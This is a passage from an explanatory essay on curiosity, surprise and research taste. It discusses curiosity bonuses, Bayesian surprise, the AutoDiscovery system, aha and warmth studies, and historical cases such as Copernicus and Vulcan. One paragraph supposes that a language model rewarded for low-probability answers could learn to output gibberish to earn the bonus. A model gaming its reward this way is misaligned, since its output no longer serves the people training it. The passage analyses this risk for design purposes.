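This breaks down if the environment contains a source of pure noise, such as a screen showing static. Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 at random, with equal chances. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. More generally, if an observation has mean μ and variance σ², a prediction m has an expected squared error of

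σ² + (m − μ)².

Learning can reduce the second term to zero but can't change the first, so the agent receives 0.25 per step for as long as it watches the pixel.

A new corridor might offer a reward of 0.40 on the first step, and half as much on each later step as the agent learns to predict it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.40/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.73. Staying in front of the pixel is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9), or 2.5. An agent with an accurate value function will therefore walk past the unexplored corridor and watch the static forever, and the better it plans for reward, the more reliably this happens.

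In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues reduced the problem by having the agent predict only certain features of the next observation. The agent learned these features by inferring each action it took from the observations before and after it. Leaves moving in the wind don't help it infer its actions, so it could ignore them. But if the agent can change the channel on a noisy television, the picture does depend on its actions, and the problem returns.

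Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces predicting the future with predicting the output of a neural network that has fixed, random weights. A second network learns to reproduce that output for whatever the agent currently observes. Its error is large for unfamiliar sights and small for familiar ones. Because the output for a given image never changes, the second network's task has no irreducible noise, although a screen that keeps producing new images may remain rewarding for a long time.

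Learning progress removes the noise directly. If the prediction moves from m₁ to m₂, the expected fall in squared error is

[σ² + (m₁ − μ)²] − [σ² + (m₂ − μ)²] = (m₁ − μ)² − (m₂ − μ)².

The variance cancels, so once the agent has learned to predict 0.5 for the pixel, its expected reward there is zero.

### The difficulty of measuring progress

The cancellation holds only on average. A learner doesn't observe its expected error, so it has to estimate progress from a limited number of attempts. If someone guesses at random on 15 trials, the shares of correct guesses in the first seven and the last eight will differ by about 20 percentage points on average, by chance. Real learning that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% produces a change of the same size. With 400 trials, the average chance difference falls to about 4 points. A researcher who runs a few dozen experiments a year can therefore detect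 only rapid progress by this method, unless she has finer evidence than whether each prediction was right.

It is also unclear whether progress should have a sign. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue from results in machine learning that the usual formula may be suboptimal, and propose using the absolute value of the change. This would help if the student's bacteria became resistant and her predictions about the compound suddenly got worse. The signed formula would count this as negative progress and steer her away from the topic that had changed, while the absolute value would make it interesting.

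Using absolute values has two drawbacks, however. Chance differences on a random topic are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they average out under the signed formula, but their absolute values don't. In the 15-trial example, the random topic would keep earning about 20 points. The signed formula also limits the total reward from a topic to the learner's first error minus its last, because the terms in between cancel, as they do in Ng and colleagues' bonuses. With absolute values, a learner that forgot a topic and relearned it would be rewarded for both the forgetting and the relearning.

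Another difficulty is that a learner can't measure progress on something it has never tried. A preference for novelty would lead it to try new topics, and people seem to have this preference. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that participants stayed longer in an environment while they were learning faster there. Their choice of where to go next depended on both the progress they expected and how new the place looked. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reported the same combination in 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game on a touchscreen. Children who cared more about progress also learned better. If four-year-olds already choose this way, people probably don't need a career of feedback on their work to learn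 to do it.

The same considerations apply to training language models. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a model trained with a method like that of Zhao and colleagues learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because no answer scores better than the average. When the model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is the same expression as in the curve for trivia questions and is largest when p is one half.

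A developer could therefore choose problems that the model solves about half the time. But the model might also be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question whose official answer was recorded at random, at least until it memorised that answer. Measuring progress would help to expose a set of such questions, since practice on some would not improve performance on others. However, this requires many attempts. With 64 attempts before an update and 64 after it, the estimated change on a problem with a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a true gain of 5 points could not be distinguished from noise. Pooling a hundred similar problems reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points, but the developer has to know which problems are similar.

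A curiosity bonus could also apply to answers, rewarding the model for those to which it assigns a low probability. This is the opposite of rewarding self-certainty, and it would work against the narrowing that He and colleagues observed when models trained on their own confidence. But a string of random words also has a very low probability, so the model could learn to produce gibberish unless only answers that pass an outside check can earn the bonus.

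### The value of information

Decision theory has an exact measure of what an observation is worth. Let a be an action, U the worth of the outcome, and o what the observation might show. The value of information is

VoI = E[maxₐ E(U | a, o)] − maxₐ E(U | a).

The value of an observation is the expected result of choosing after making it minus the expected result of choosing now. Its net value also subtracts the cost of making the observation.

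Suppose the student thinks her compound has a 20% chance of working. Success would be worth 100 to her, and the remaining work would take resources worth 30. Carrying on is worth 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10, so without more information she should stop, which is worth 0. A pilot experiment that settled the question would let her carry on only if the compound worked. That option is worth 0.2 × (100 − 30) = 14, so she should run the pilot if it takes resources worth less than 14.

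She also wonders whether the stray colony is a contaminant or a mutant, and thinks the two are equally likely. If she will throw the plate away in either case, the value of finding out is zero. Yet the answer would give her 1 bit of information, compared with 0.72 bits from the pilot. *Decision, Inference, and Information* recounts that researchers have often built curious agents to maximise expected information gain. Given only these two questions, such an agent would examine the colony.

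Nobody can do this calculation for every choice they make in a day. Research taste is largely a learned feel for what its result would be. It includes the ability to think of experiments that are likely to be informative and to tell better proposals from worse ones. A rough version of it evolved as the sense of fun, which leads young animals to practise movements and social skills they will need. But this instinct doesn't extend to a newly synthesised material or an unfamiliar mathematical object, so a beginner can't sense which experiments on them would be revealing. Some general habits, such as open-mindedness, carry over between fields, but the rest has to come from experience in the particular field.

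That experience can accumulate faster than verdicts on finished projects. Within days of an experiment, the student can see whether it changed her predictions and compare this with what she had expected to learn. She can do so dozens of times a year, and the correction comes from the bacteria, not from her own opinion. This supports the view that people learn research from a dense signal, and it explains where part of the signal's content comes from. But she can learn only which experiments are informative from these results, and she may have to wait for the slow verdicts to find out whether the information was worth having.

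Curiosity should be a good substitute for the value of information early in a project, when almost anything she learns about her strain may affect a later decision. It even has an advantage then, because the formula includes only the decisions she has already thought of. The substitute gets worse as the goal becomes more specific. By the eighth month, she could still learn plenty about the strain quickly, but little of it would change what she does next. A reward for learning progress would not prevent this kind of distraction, because it counts better predictions on any topic equally.

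It can also lead her to give up too soon. On a hard problem, her predictions may not improve for months before a new method works, while almost any other topic would offer more progress. She can justify staying only by estimating what the answer would be worth and how likely she is to reach it.

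## Surprise and the handling of unexpected results

Curiosity leads the student to run an experiment, and she is surprised if the result contradicts her expectation, for instance if her compound makes the bacteria grow faster. Confidence can grow as she rethinks the same evidence, but surprise requires something outside her to contradict her prediction. A mislabelled bottle can do this too, and at first it feels the same as a discovery.

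### Unexpected results in working laboratories

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar wanted to record scientific thinking as it happened. He approached six laboratories, chose four that worked on molecular biology, and spent a year in them. He used the first four months to get to know the scientists. According to the Foresight Institute's *Learning from science*, he taped meetings, filmed interviews, and read notebooks, grant proposals and rough drafts of papers.

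According to a Times Higher Education account of six years of this work, more than half of the experiments discussed in his recordings gave unexpected results. In some laboratories, more than 75% of the data was unexpected. Scientists probably spend more of their meetings on results that puzzle them, so the recordings may overstate the share. Still, unexpected results seem far too common for a laboratory to follow up every one.

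The scientists usually blamed the method first when a result was unexpected. They repeated the experiment and took the result seriously only if it appeared again. Dunbar also rejected the idea that a single revolutionary result makes scientists revise their thinking.

This caution is reasonable when mistakes are more common than discoveries. Suppose the student thinks there is a 2% chance that her compound can speed up growth. If it can, her experiment will show this 80% of the time. If it can't, some mistake will produce the same result 10% of the time. After one such result, the probability that the effect is real is

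(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14.

She should still bet on a mistake. A second result of the same kind raises the probability to 57%, and a third raises it to 91%.

These figures hold only if a mistake in one run doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely, but it often does. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible Research a Cautionary Tale* (2014) describes two laboratories that moved to new universities and could no longer reproduce their own results. Both eventually found that tiny differences in the ions in the local water had altered their solutions. In other laboratories, cells near the top of an incubator differed from those at the bottom because an internal fan was shaking them. If the student's water is at fault, it will affect every repetition, and she could run the experiment ten times without raising the probability above 14% unless she changes the water.

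A scientist can also blame the method for too long. Global Cognition describes a simulated experiment in which students had to work out how certain genes were controlled, and the results contradicted their first hypothesis. None of the students who kept looking for evidence to support it found the true mechanism. Those who switched to explaining the odd results tended to succeed. However, nobody assigned the students to these approaches, so the second group may have been better at the task. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn cite work by Chinn and Brewer in which practising scientists' responses to an anomaly also varied, from changing the theory to ignoring the anomaly.

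### A program that follows surprises

In 1932, the biochemist Hans Krebs showed that the body makes urea through a cycle of reactions. Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon modelled his reasoning in a program, KEKADA, which they published in 1988 and tested on further problems. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) explains how the program works.

Before each experiment, KEKADA sets an expected range for the result, such as a urea production rate of 2 to 10 units for liver tissue. A human user then enters the actual result. If the rate is 7, the program adjusts its confidence in the hypothesis it was testing and carries on. If the rate is 20, it drops its current plan and investigates the unexpected result instead.

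The program has several general strategies for investigating a surprise. It can vary the apparatus to make the effect larger, test whether related substances behave the same way, remove ingredients one at a time, examine each stage of a process separately, or look for a link with another anomaly. Each strategy suggests hypotheses and experiments to test them, and any of these experiments may produce a new surprise.

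In one run, KEKADA started from the unexpected fact that the amino acid ornithine produces ammonia in kidney tissue. Its attempts to enlarge the effect failed, but other amino acids also produced ammonia, so it began to study amino acids in general. One of them, glutamic acid, then yielded less keto acid than expected. KEKADA proposed adding arsenite to block a side reaction that might be using up the keto acid. It expected the amount of ammonia to stay the same, but the amount increased. This third surprise led KEKADA to hypothesize that something had been consuming ammonia, and combining ammonia with glutamic acid produced glutamine. Krebs had made the same discovery in 1933, when nobody knew that glutamine played any role in metabolism.

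KEKADA also rediscovered the urea cycle, the structure of common alcohol, and the production of an electric current by magnetism. Of its 43 rules, 28 don't depend on the field, and it used 31 in more than one task. Even so, Kulkarni and Simon concede that it would not make a good experimental scientist in its present form, partly because real scientists use many more strategies.

KEKADA's designers took its strategies from records of how scientists worked, rather than having the program learn them from reward. It is therefore evidence that surprise can direct attention well once a learner knows how to respond to it. KEKADA also depends on reliable results, because none of the strategies described above treats a surprising result as a possible error. If the user typed 20 instead of 2, the program would abandon its work to investigate the mistyped value.

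### The size of a surprise

KEKADA treats any result outside the expected range as a surprise. Bayesian surprise, a measure that Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed in 2005, also gives the surprise a size. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the belief held after the evidence from the belief held before it. For a yes-or-no hypothesis whose probability changes from p to q, this is

BS = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

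If the student's belief in a hypothesis falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the surprise is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36 nats,

where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If her belief rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the surprise is only about 0.02 nats.

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation shifts an agent's beliefs, and an improbable observation may not shift them at all. The measure therefore avoids a problem with prediction-error bonuses, which can keep rewarding an agent for observing unpredictable noise. Once an agent is sure that the pixels on a screen are random, another picture doesn't change its beliefs, so the Bayesian surprise is zero.

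A large change of belief can still be useless, as it would be for the stray colony that the student will throw away anyway.

### A search for surprising hypotheses

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, used this measure to guide a system that chooses its own research questions. The group, based mainly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gave the system datasets but no research goal. For each hypothesis, it goes through the following steps:

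1. A language model proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis that predicts the outcome.
2. The system asks a model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. The number of "true" answers, k₁, gives the prior belief.
3. The system writes and runs Python code for the experiment, with up to six attempts to get it working, and then analyses and reviews the result.
4. It shows the result to the model and asks another 30 times, which gives k₂ "true" answers.
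5. It combines the two sets of answers and scores the change in belief.

The system represents each belief as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The average belief is (1 + k₁)/32 before the experiment and (1 + k₁ + k₂)/62 after it. In the original version, a result counts as a surprise only if the average reaches or crosses 0.5, and every surprise earns a reward of 1. These invented cases show the effect of that rule:

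| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Average belief before | Average belief after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 16 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0 |

A slight shift in belief on an open question earns the full reward, even though nearly reversing a unanimous belief earns nothing. In February 2026, the group described a revised version in which the reward grows with the size of the shift and the model can choose among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

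The group combines the two sets of answers with a formula because the model doesn't combine them reliably itself. GPT-4o started with a belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After the model read 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, as if it had held no earlier opinion. The formula gave 0.74. However, the formula treats 30 answers about one experiment as 30 separate pieces of evidence, although they all rest on the same result.

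To decide where to look next, the system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis builds on the results along its branch. It chooses between branches by the score

surprises/N + C√(2 ln M / N),

where N is the number of experiments in the branch and M is the number in the larger branch that contains it. The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises, the second favours neglected ones, and C sets the balance. With C = 1 and M = 110, a branch with 40 surprises in 100 experiments scores 0.71, and one with 3 in 10 scores 1.27, so the system tries the less explored branch.

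AutoDiscovery was tested on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than the other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. When GPT-4o was replaced with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, AutoDiscovery lost its advantage over a simpler search that always pursued the best branch.

They then recruited people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field to rate hypotheses from four datasets. About 67% of the hypotheses the system selected using Bayesian surprise also surprised the raters. When the system instead searched for hypotheses that the model said were surprising, interesting or useful, 11%, 15% and 21% of them, respectively, surprised the raters.

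The 67% figure measures surprise only indirectly. The questionnaire asked raters how strongly they believed each hypothesis, not whether the result surprised them, so "surprise" presumably means that their belief disagreed with the result. Raters also scored the hypotheses from all four searches as about equally interesting (0.73 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1) and equally useful (0.78 to 0.80). Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. Another possibility is that searching for surprise turns up results that people didn't expect, but no more of the results they need.

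### Dependence on earlier beliefs

Whether a well-known finding surprises a model may depend on whether the model has read the relevant paper. Poor judgement also increases surprise. Suppose a learner tests many hypotheses, half of them true, and each experiment shows conclusively whether its hypothesis is true. If the learner gives every hypothesis a probability of 0.5, its surprise is 0.69 nats each time. If it gives every hypothesis a probability of 0.9, its surprise is 2.30 nats when it is wrong and 0.11 when it is right, for an average of 1.20. Training a model to maximise surprise could therefore reward overconfidence. AutoDiscovery avoids this by using the surprise score only to direct its search, not to train the model.

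The original system had a related fault. It measured each surprise against the model's initial beliefs and ignored what the search had already found. If it found that income predicts savings among women, the same result among women over 40 could count as a second surprise. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief.

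In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3, a net drop of about 37%. The earlier findings removed more than half of the original surprises but also created some new ones. The researchers also asked experts in neuroscience and social science about 76 hypotheses that had counted as surprises. The experts agreed that earlier findings were informative for 30% of the neuroscience hypotheses and 25% of the social science ones, so those results may not have been truly surprising.

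Using the corrected surprise as the reward made almost no difference to how many real surprises the search found, but changing how the system chose hypotheses helped. The improved system skips hypotheses if earlier findings have already shifted the model's belief about them, prefers those least like earlier ones, and removes duplicates. Together, these changes produced about 31% more surprises by the corrected measure, and the improved system did about as well with the old reward.

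The system in *BayesEvolve* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses its beliefs to predict how good each candidate will be, then adds an uncertainty bonus that shrinks over time. It needed fewer trials than systems relying on archives or memories of past attempts, but Wu and colleagues have so far tested it only on artificial optimisation problems.

### Telling a discovery from a fault

A bug in the code, a bad dataset and a discovery can each move a belief from 0.9 to 0.2, and all three then get the same surprise score, 1.36 nats. Taking results at face value also raises the score. Because the student allowed for mistakes, the first sign of faster growth raised her belief only from 0.02 to 0.14, a surprise of 0.16 nats. If she had trusted the experiment and raised her belief to 0.9, the surprise would have been 3.2 nats.

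AutoDiscovery checks its work, and in 175 experiments on one dataset, members of the research team judged about 98% of the plans valid and 98% of the programs faithful to them. But a faithful program will still give a false result if someone recorded a column of the data the wrong way round. Human raters agreeing that a result is surprising doesn't rule out such an error, because a false result that contradicts common sense will surprise people too.

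Rerunning the same code would reproduce the result whichever of the three had caused it. Writing a new analysis of the same data would usually expose a bug, but exposing a bad dataset takes new data. The improved search hinders such checks because it discards hypotheses that closely match ones it has already tested. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting given stronger or conflicting evidence.

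An experienced microbiologist also knows which experimental faults are common and what each would look like, so she can repeat the experiment in a way that distinguishes between them. A plate with the solvent but no compound tests whether the solvent feeds the bacteria, and using water from another building tests the water supply. Her estimates of how common these faults are correspond to the 10% in the student's calculation. Without them, she couldn't tell how much a surprising result should change her mind.

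Like a feel for informative experiments, this knowledge can grow without anyone judging a finished project. If the student suspects the water and changes it, she may soon know whether she was right. AutoDiscovery can't collect data beyond what it is given, so it has no comparable way to find out that a surprising result came from a problem with the data.

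## The sense that an idea is promising

Surprise comes after a result, but the student also has to choose which ideas to test before she has any results. One idea seems promising to her and another seems like a dead end. This sense of promise works like a value function, because it predicts how a line of work will turn out long before the work is finished. Mathematicians and scientists have described it from their own experience. Psychologists have measured a small-scale version by asking people how close they feel to solving a puzzle.

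### Beauty as a filter

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré described how he discovered a class of functions that he named Fuchsian. After spending fifteen days trying to prove that no such functions could exist, he established during a sleepless night that they did. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus during a geological excursion, he realized that the transformations he had used to define them were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt perfectly certain, carried on with his conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

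Poincaré supposed that the mind unconsciously forms a great many combinations of ideas, nearly all of them useless, and that the few that reach awareness are those that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty. In a beautiful combination, the parts fit together so well that the mind can take in the whole without losing the details. He expected such combinations to be useful because they often point to a general law.

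Even a rough filter of this kind would save a lot of work. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 possible combinations are useful, and that the filter lets through 8 of those 10 and 1% of the rest. The mathematician then considers about 108 combinations, of which roughly 1 in 14 is useful, instead of 1 in 1,000. She also loses two useful ideas and never finds out, because they don't come to mind for her to check.

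Poincaré admitted that a false idea sometimes brings as vivid a feeling of certainty as a true one. He noticed this especially with ideas that came to him in bed, half asleep. The false ideas would almost always have been elegant if true, which he took as support for his theory. This suggests that the filter responds to elegance, but it also means that elegance can't replace a proof. He also misjudged which direction to work in, and spent the first fifteen days trying to prove the opposite of the truth.

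### Sensing that a discovery is near

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1957), in *Problem Solving*, considered an earlier judgement, the choice of a problem. Before knowing the method or the result, a scientist has to guess whether a solution exists, whether she can reach it, and whether it will be worth the labour and money. Choosing a safer problem doesn't remove the risk, because mediocre results may not be worth the labour and money either. Polanyi considered recognising a good problem a discovery in itself. He claimed that experience shows scientists can make such guesses fairly reliably, but he gave no figures.

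Plato's *Meno* contains an argument that searching for a solution should be impossible. Someone who already knows the solution has no problem, and someone who doesn't know it can't tell what to look for. In a reply quoted by Mars Hill Audio, Polanyi says that a "gradient of deepening coherence" guides the scientist. As she works, the clues fit together better or worse, and she follows the improvement. She can therefore make progress by responding to changes, as a temporal-difference learner does, without knowing what the solution will look like.

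Polanyi likened solving a mathematical problem to solving a crossword clue, where the solver has only hints about a word she doesn't yet know. Someone looking for a mislaid pen, by contrast, knows exactly what she is looking for, and someone trying to recall a forgotten name falls between the two.

In the tip-of-the-tongue state, a person can't recall something, such as a name, but feels that she knows it and is about to remember it. Shen, Friedman and colleagues (2022), in *Alpha Suppression Is Associated with the Tip-of-the-Tongue (TOT) State*, call this the strongest and best-studied case of "almost knowing". They suggest that a similar judgement that the answer is not too far away motivates people to pursue a problem. In recordings from 26 students, alpha brain waves (8 to 12 cycles per second) were weaker when the students were in this state than when they didn't know the answer. But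 a researcher's sense of being close must come from something else, such as a resemblance to problems she has seen before, because the answer to a research question, unlike a forgotten name, isn't already in anyone's memory.

She may not be able to say what the resemblance is. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, cites an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon began to anticipate the shocks, though they couldn't identify which syllables preceded them. Medical students likewise take weeks to learn to see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and no teacher can put all of that knowledge into words. Polanyi concluded that intuition is "a work-a-day skill for scientific guessing". But both of his examples involve frequent practice, and the shocks provided quick feedback. They make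 it plausible that a person can learn to make forecasts she can't explain, but not that she can learn to do so from outcomes that are years away.

*Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes a later passage in which Polanyi treats "the knowledge of approaching discovery" as the model case of scientific knowledge. In an extract that Shen and colleagues reproduce, his example is Einstein, who met a puzzle about light as a boy and stayed convinced through years of frustration that he could solve it. Histories of science seldom include people who felt equally sure and found nothing, so testing whether the feeling predicts discovery requires a record of it from before anyone knows the outcome.

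### Ratings of closeness

In 1987, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe collected records of this kind. At regular intervals, people who were working on a problem rated how "warm" they were, as in the children's game of hunting for a hidden object. Some of the problems required a series of steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Others depended on seeing the problem in a new way. In one of these, water lilies on a lake double in area every day and cover the lake after 60 days, and the solver has to say when they covered half of it. (The answer is day 59.)

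*Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016) found that warmth rose gradually before people correctly solved step-by-step problems but hardly rose before they solved insight problems. A gradual rise would be more useful to a learner. Suppose warmth is an estimate of success between 0 and 1. If it runs 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00, each step produces a temporal-difference error of +0.25, and the learner can reward all three steps. If it runs 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 1.00, the first two steps produce no error and the last produces +0.90, so the learner rewards only the last step, even if the first two made the solution possible.

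The two groups of problems may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty. Two later studies avoided this by using a single kind of problem and asking people after each one whether they'd had an "aha" experience.

Hedne and colleagues showed 51 students 15-second videos of 32 magic tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. The students could watch each video up to three times, and between viewings they rated their warmth, meaning how close they felt to a solution, on a scale from 1 to 100. They pressed a key when they had a solution, then said whether it had seemed to come out of nowhere. They said it had for 29% of the 971 solutions analyzed.

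The students' warmth ratings did not differ reliably between aha solutions and the others. From the first rating to the second-to-last, warmth rose by an average of 2.9 points before aha solutions and 0.3 points before the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Including the final rating, the average rises were 12.9 and 11.7 points. Only 212 solutions qualified for the main comparison, each with three or four ratings.

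*Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues, 2018) reported a pattern closer to the original one. The 36 participants saw three words, such as "power", "shoe" and "radish", and had 30 seconds to find a fourth that forms a compound with each (here, "horse"). About every five seconds, they rated their warmth from 0 to 4. Over the last three ratings before a correct solution, warmth rose by an average of 2.59 points if the solution came with an aha and 1.43 points if it didn't. It started lower and finished higher before an aha. On unsolved riddles, average warmth rose slightly but stayed between 0 and 1.

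To explain the conflict, Kizilirmak and colleagues point out that aha solutions were much rarer in the magic-trick study, which made its estimates less precise. The definition given to the students watching magic tricks also mentioned only suddenness, while the one given to the riddle solvers included conviction and a positive feeling. The riddle study kept the final rating in its main comparison, while Hedne and colleagues dropped it because a person may already have the answer when giving that rating. This could happen with riddles too, so part of the late jump may come from people who had just solved the riddle.

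Neither study establishes that warmth predicts success. The low ratings for unsolved riddles are encouraging, but the analysis left out wrong answers, so it can't show whether people also felt warm before a mistake. In earlier work by Metcalfe, high confidence just before the answer to an insight problem predicted an error. Hedne and colleagues suggest that people were persuading themselves to accept a poor answer. All of these tasks took minutes at most, and a sense of closeness may work differently over a nine-month project.

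### The accuracy of an aha

An aha seems to be a better sign of success than rising warmth. In the magic-trick study, two professional magicians judged 57% of the aha solutions correct, compared with 37% of the others. Some of this gap may be due to the tricks, because certain tricks produced an aha much more often than others and may have been easier. Students were also more confident in their aha solutions, although the instructions had not mentioned confidence. The table gives their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 100.

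| Type of solution | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With an aha | 81 | 74 |
| Without an aha | 74 | 66 |

The students were as sure of wrong solutions that came with an aha as they were of correct solutions that came without one. They were also more likely to stick with a wrong solution if it had come with an aha. In a multiple-choice test straight afterwards, they said they had picked the option closest to their wrong solution in 63% of cases after an aha and 51% without one. For correct solutions, the figures were 79% and 78%.

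Hedne and colleagues argue that confidence is less informative about whether a solution is correct when the solution came with an aha. They scored how well each student's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect separation. The average was reliably above chance for solutions without an aha (0.64) but not for aha solutions (0.57). The difference between the two averages was not significant, so this part of the argument needs more data.

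Experimenters can also induce the feeling when it has no bearing on the truth. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed people general claims in which one word was scrambled. People who had an aha moment when they unscrambled the word tended to rate the claim as truer, even though solving an anagram is no evidence for the claim. Hilary Grimmer and colleagues had people study a list of related words, then gave them anagrams that closely resembled other words on the same theme. Some people wrongly answered with the word that fit the theme and felt a sudden sense of insight.

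People can have an aha without finding the solution themselves. When Kizilirmak and colleagues showed participants the answers to riddles they had failed to solve, the participants reported an aha 57% of the time. The feeling seems to mark the moment when an idea suddenly makes sense, which usually happens because the idea is right but can also happen because it is familiar or the person was well prepared for it. A student who suddenly sees how her compound might work should therefore consider the idea more likely to be right, but still test it, however strong the feeling is.

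Many research ideas address problems that have no single correct answer. *Metacognitive Feelings as a Source of Information for the Creative Process* (Puente-Díaz, 2023) reviews experiments in which people came up with ideas for tasks such as marketing problems and then judged their own work. People whose ideas came easily tended to rate them higher than independent judges did. It is less clear whether this led them to choose badly. In one study, overrating was associated with poorer selection of the best idea, while in another, ease was associated with better selection. Deciding what to try first depends on how the ideas are ranked, and a person can rank her ideas correctly even if she overrates all of them.

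### How taste might be learned

A sense of beauty can help only if beautiful ideas tend to be right. In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister proposed an explanation of how this could happen. When theories with a certain feature, such as a particular kind of symmetry, keep working, scientists come to find the feature beautiful and prefer new theories that have it. He called this aesthetic induction.

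A simple learning rule illustrates the idea. Let w be how much scientists value a feature, and let y be 1 if a theory with that feature succeeds and 0 if it fails. After each outcome,

w ← w + α(y − w),

where α sets how fast taste changes. This resembles the running average of confidence in Guggenmos's model, but here the outcomes come from the world. It would also help with the shortage of verdicts in a single career, because the outcomes include everybody's theories and teachers can pass on the resulting taste.

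The disadvantage is that taste learned this way lags behind events. With α = 0.1, a feature that scientists value at 0.9 is still at 0.53 after five failures in a row. If each test takes ten years, they will take fifty years to become nearly indifferent to it.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that a preference for beautiful theories has misled her field. She says physicists working on fundamental theories have favoured simplicity, elegance and "naturalness" (roughly, the absence of unexplained very large or very small numbers), with few new experimental results to correct them. Many expected the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, to find the extra particles predicted by supersymmetry, a theory they admired partly for its beauty. The collider had found none by the time she wrote.

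Her charge is compatible with McAllister's proposal. If taste summarises past successes, it should be reliable only while new problems resemble old ones and results keep arriving. Physicists could then have had good reasons to trust their taste in 1970 and weaker ones in 2010, without noticing any difference in how beautiful theories seemed. Similarly, Ptasczynski's participants grew surer of their preferences even when the scratch cards stayed covered.

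Even a steady supply of results would not show scientists all the errors in their taste. They develop the ideas they find promising and drop the rest, so they find out when a promising idea fails but rarely when one they dropped would have worked. A researcher whose taste is too narrow could therefore have an excellent record on the projects she chose. A model trained to judge research ideas from published work would have the same problem.

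### Judgement ahead of verification

In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year, an effect called parallax. Nobody could see this shift, and ancient astronomers reasonably took that as evidence against his proposal. The shift is tiny because the stars are so far away, and Friedrich Bessel first measured it in 1838.

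Copernicus revived the idea in 1543 without this evidence. His system predicted the positions of the planets no better than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, and it was no simpler overall. Its one real attraction was its explanation of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy needed a special mechanism for this, but in Copernicus's system it follows automatically, because the Earth and the other planets pass one another in their orbits.

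The system also implied that Venus should show a full set of phases like the moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. But Tycho Brahe had by then proposed that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the Earth, and his system implied the same phases. The sun-centred view became so convincing because Kepler later replaced the circles with ellipses and Newton explained both the orbits and falling objects with a single law of gravity. Astronomers could therefore choose well long before anyone measured parallax, though the first to do so had to choose before most of the good reasons existed.

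Copernicus's taste also misled him. He believed that heavenly bodies must move uniformly in circles, so he rejected Ptolemy's equant, a device that broke this rule. The equant happened to be a good approximation to the uneven speed of a planet on an ellipse, and without it Copernicus had to add more small circles. He had no observations that could show he was right about the sun but wrong about the circles.

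The search for new planets makes a cleaner comparison because the reasoning was the same in both cases. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there.

Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions. The whole ellipse turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than the pull of the known planets can explain. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, later called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it didn't exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915.

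Anyone who had learned from the discovery of Neptune would have expected Vulcan to be a good bet, and it probably was. The sense that an idea is promising can be reasonable and still be wrong, so one success or failure is weak evidence about a researcher's taste.

### Persistence and stubbornness

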